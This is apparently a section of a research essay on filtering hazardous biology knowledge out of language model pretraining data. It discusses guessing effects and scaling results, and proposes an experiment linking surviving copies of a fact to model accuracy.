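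Guessing and general knowledge are hard to separate. Suppose a question offers −300 °C, 312 °C, 9,000 °C and 20,000 °C as the melting point of tarnite. A model that had never read about tarnite could reject the first option because nothing can be that cold, and the last two because no mineral stays solid at those temperatures. Ruling out options this way would raise its score much more on a multiple-choice test than on a cloze test, which fits the results for the strictly filtered model. That model's accuracy was 49% on the 405 questions that the larger models could guess, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model, so guessing seems to depend partly on familiarity with the subject.

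A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this explanation. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous proxy papers with false information, hoping that training on the results would suppress the knowledge further. The training often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the questions, but some true facts may have survived the rewriting.

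Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models up to 3 billion, even though larger models are better at learning from a few copies. But both studies compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, which also learns more as it grows. The gap between them can widen because a large model gains more from thousands of copies than from a few, even if it still learns something from the few. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn dangerous abilities from a small number of missed samples.

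### The missing experiment

These experiments all report average scores. None of them counts how many copies of the fact each question tests survived the filter and compares that count with whether the model answered correctly. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether surviving copies explain what filtered models know.

For each question, a researcher would search the corpus for documents that state the answer, read the candidates, and run the filter to find the number of surviving copies, j. Showing the trained model the options without the question, in several different orders, would give an estimate of its guess rate, g. The results could then be fitted to a simple formula:

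chance of a correct answer = g + (1 − g) × L(j)

L(j) is the chance that the model knows the answer when j copies survive the filter. If surviving copies explain the score, L should be close to zero at j = 0 and rise with j. If general knowledge explains it, L should already be well above zero at j = 0. If the model is only guessing, L should stay near zero for every j. If the classifier works badly on web text, the number of surviving copies should be far higher than its test recall predicts.

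Researchers could test how the number of surviving copies of a fact affects what a model knows without training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, training mixture and filtering code, so a researcher could probably reconstruct what each filter kept. One model's training data went through a much weaker filter, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents. The fact needed to answer a question would therefore have different numbers of surviving copies in different models' training data. Comparing the models' answers to the same question matters because facts with many surviving copies usually started with many copies, and they may be easier or have more related text around them.

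The number of useful questions is fairly small. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, a score of 43.0% on 868 questions means it can answer about 208, and 35.4% means about 120. Spread over several values of j, these questions would be enough to show a large effect but not to determine the exact number of copies a model needs.

A developer training its own model could run a cleaner test with invented facts. It could plant hundreds of them, such as tarnite's melting point, in the corpus, assign the number and form of the copies at random, and filter as usual. It could then also delete some of the surviving copies at random. The model couldn't infer the answers from related text, and differences in difficulty between facts would average out.

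If a search for a real fact missed the one copy that survived filtering, the researcher would attribute the model's answer to general knowledge. Before concluding this, the researcher would have to search again for each fact that the model knew but that seemed to have no copies left.
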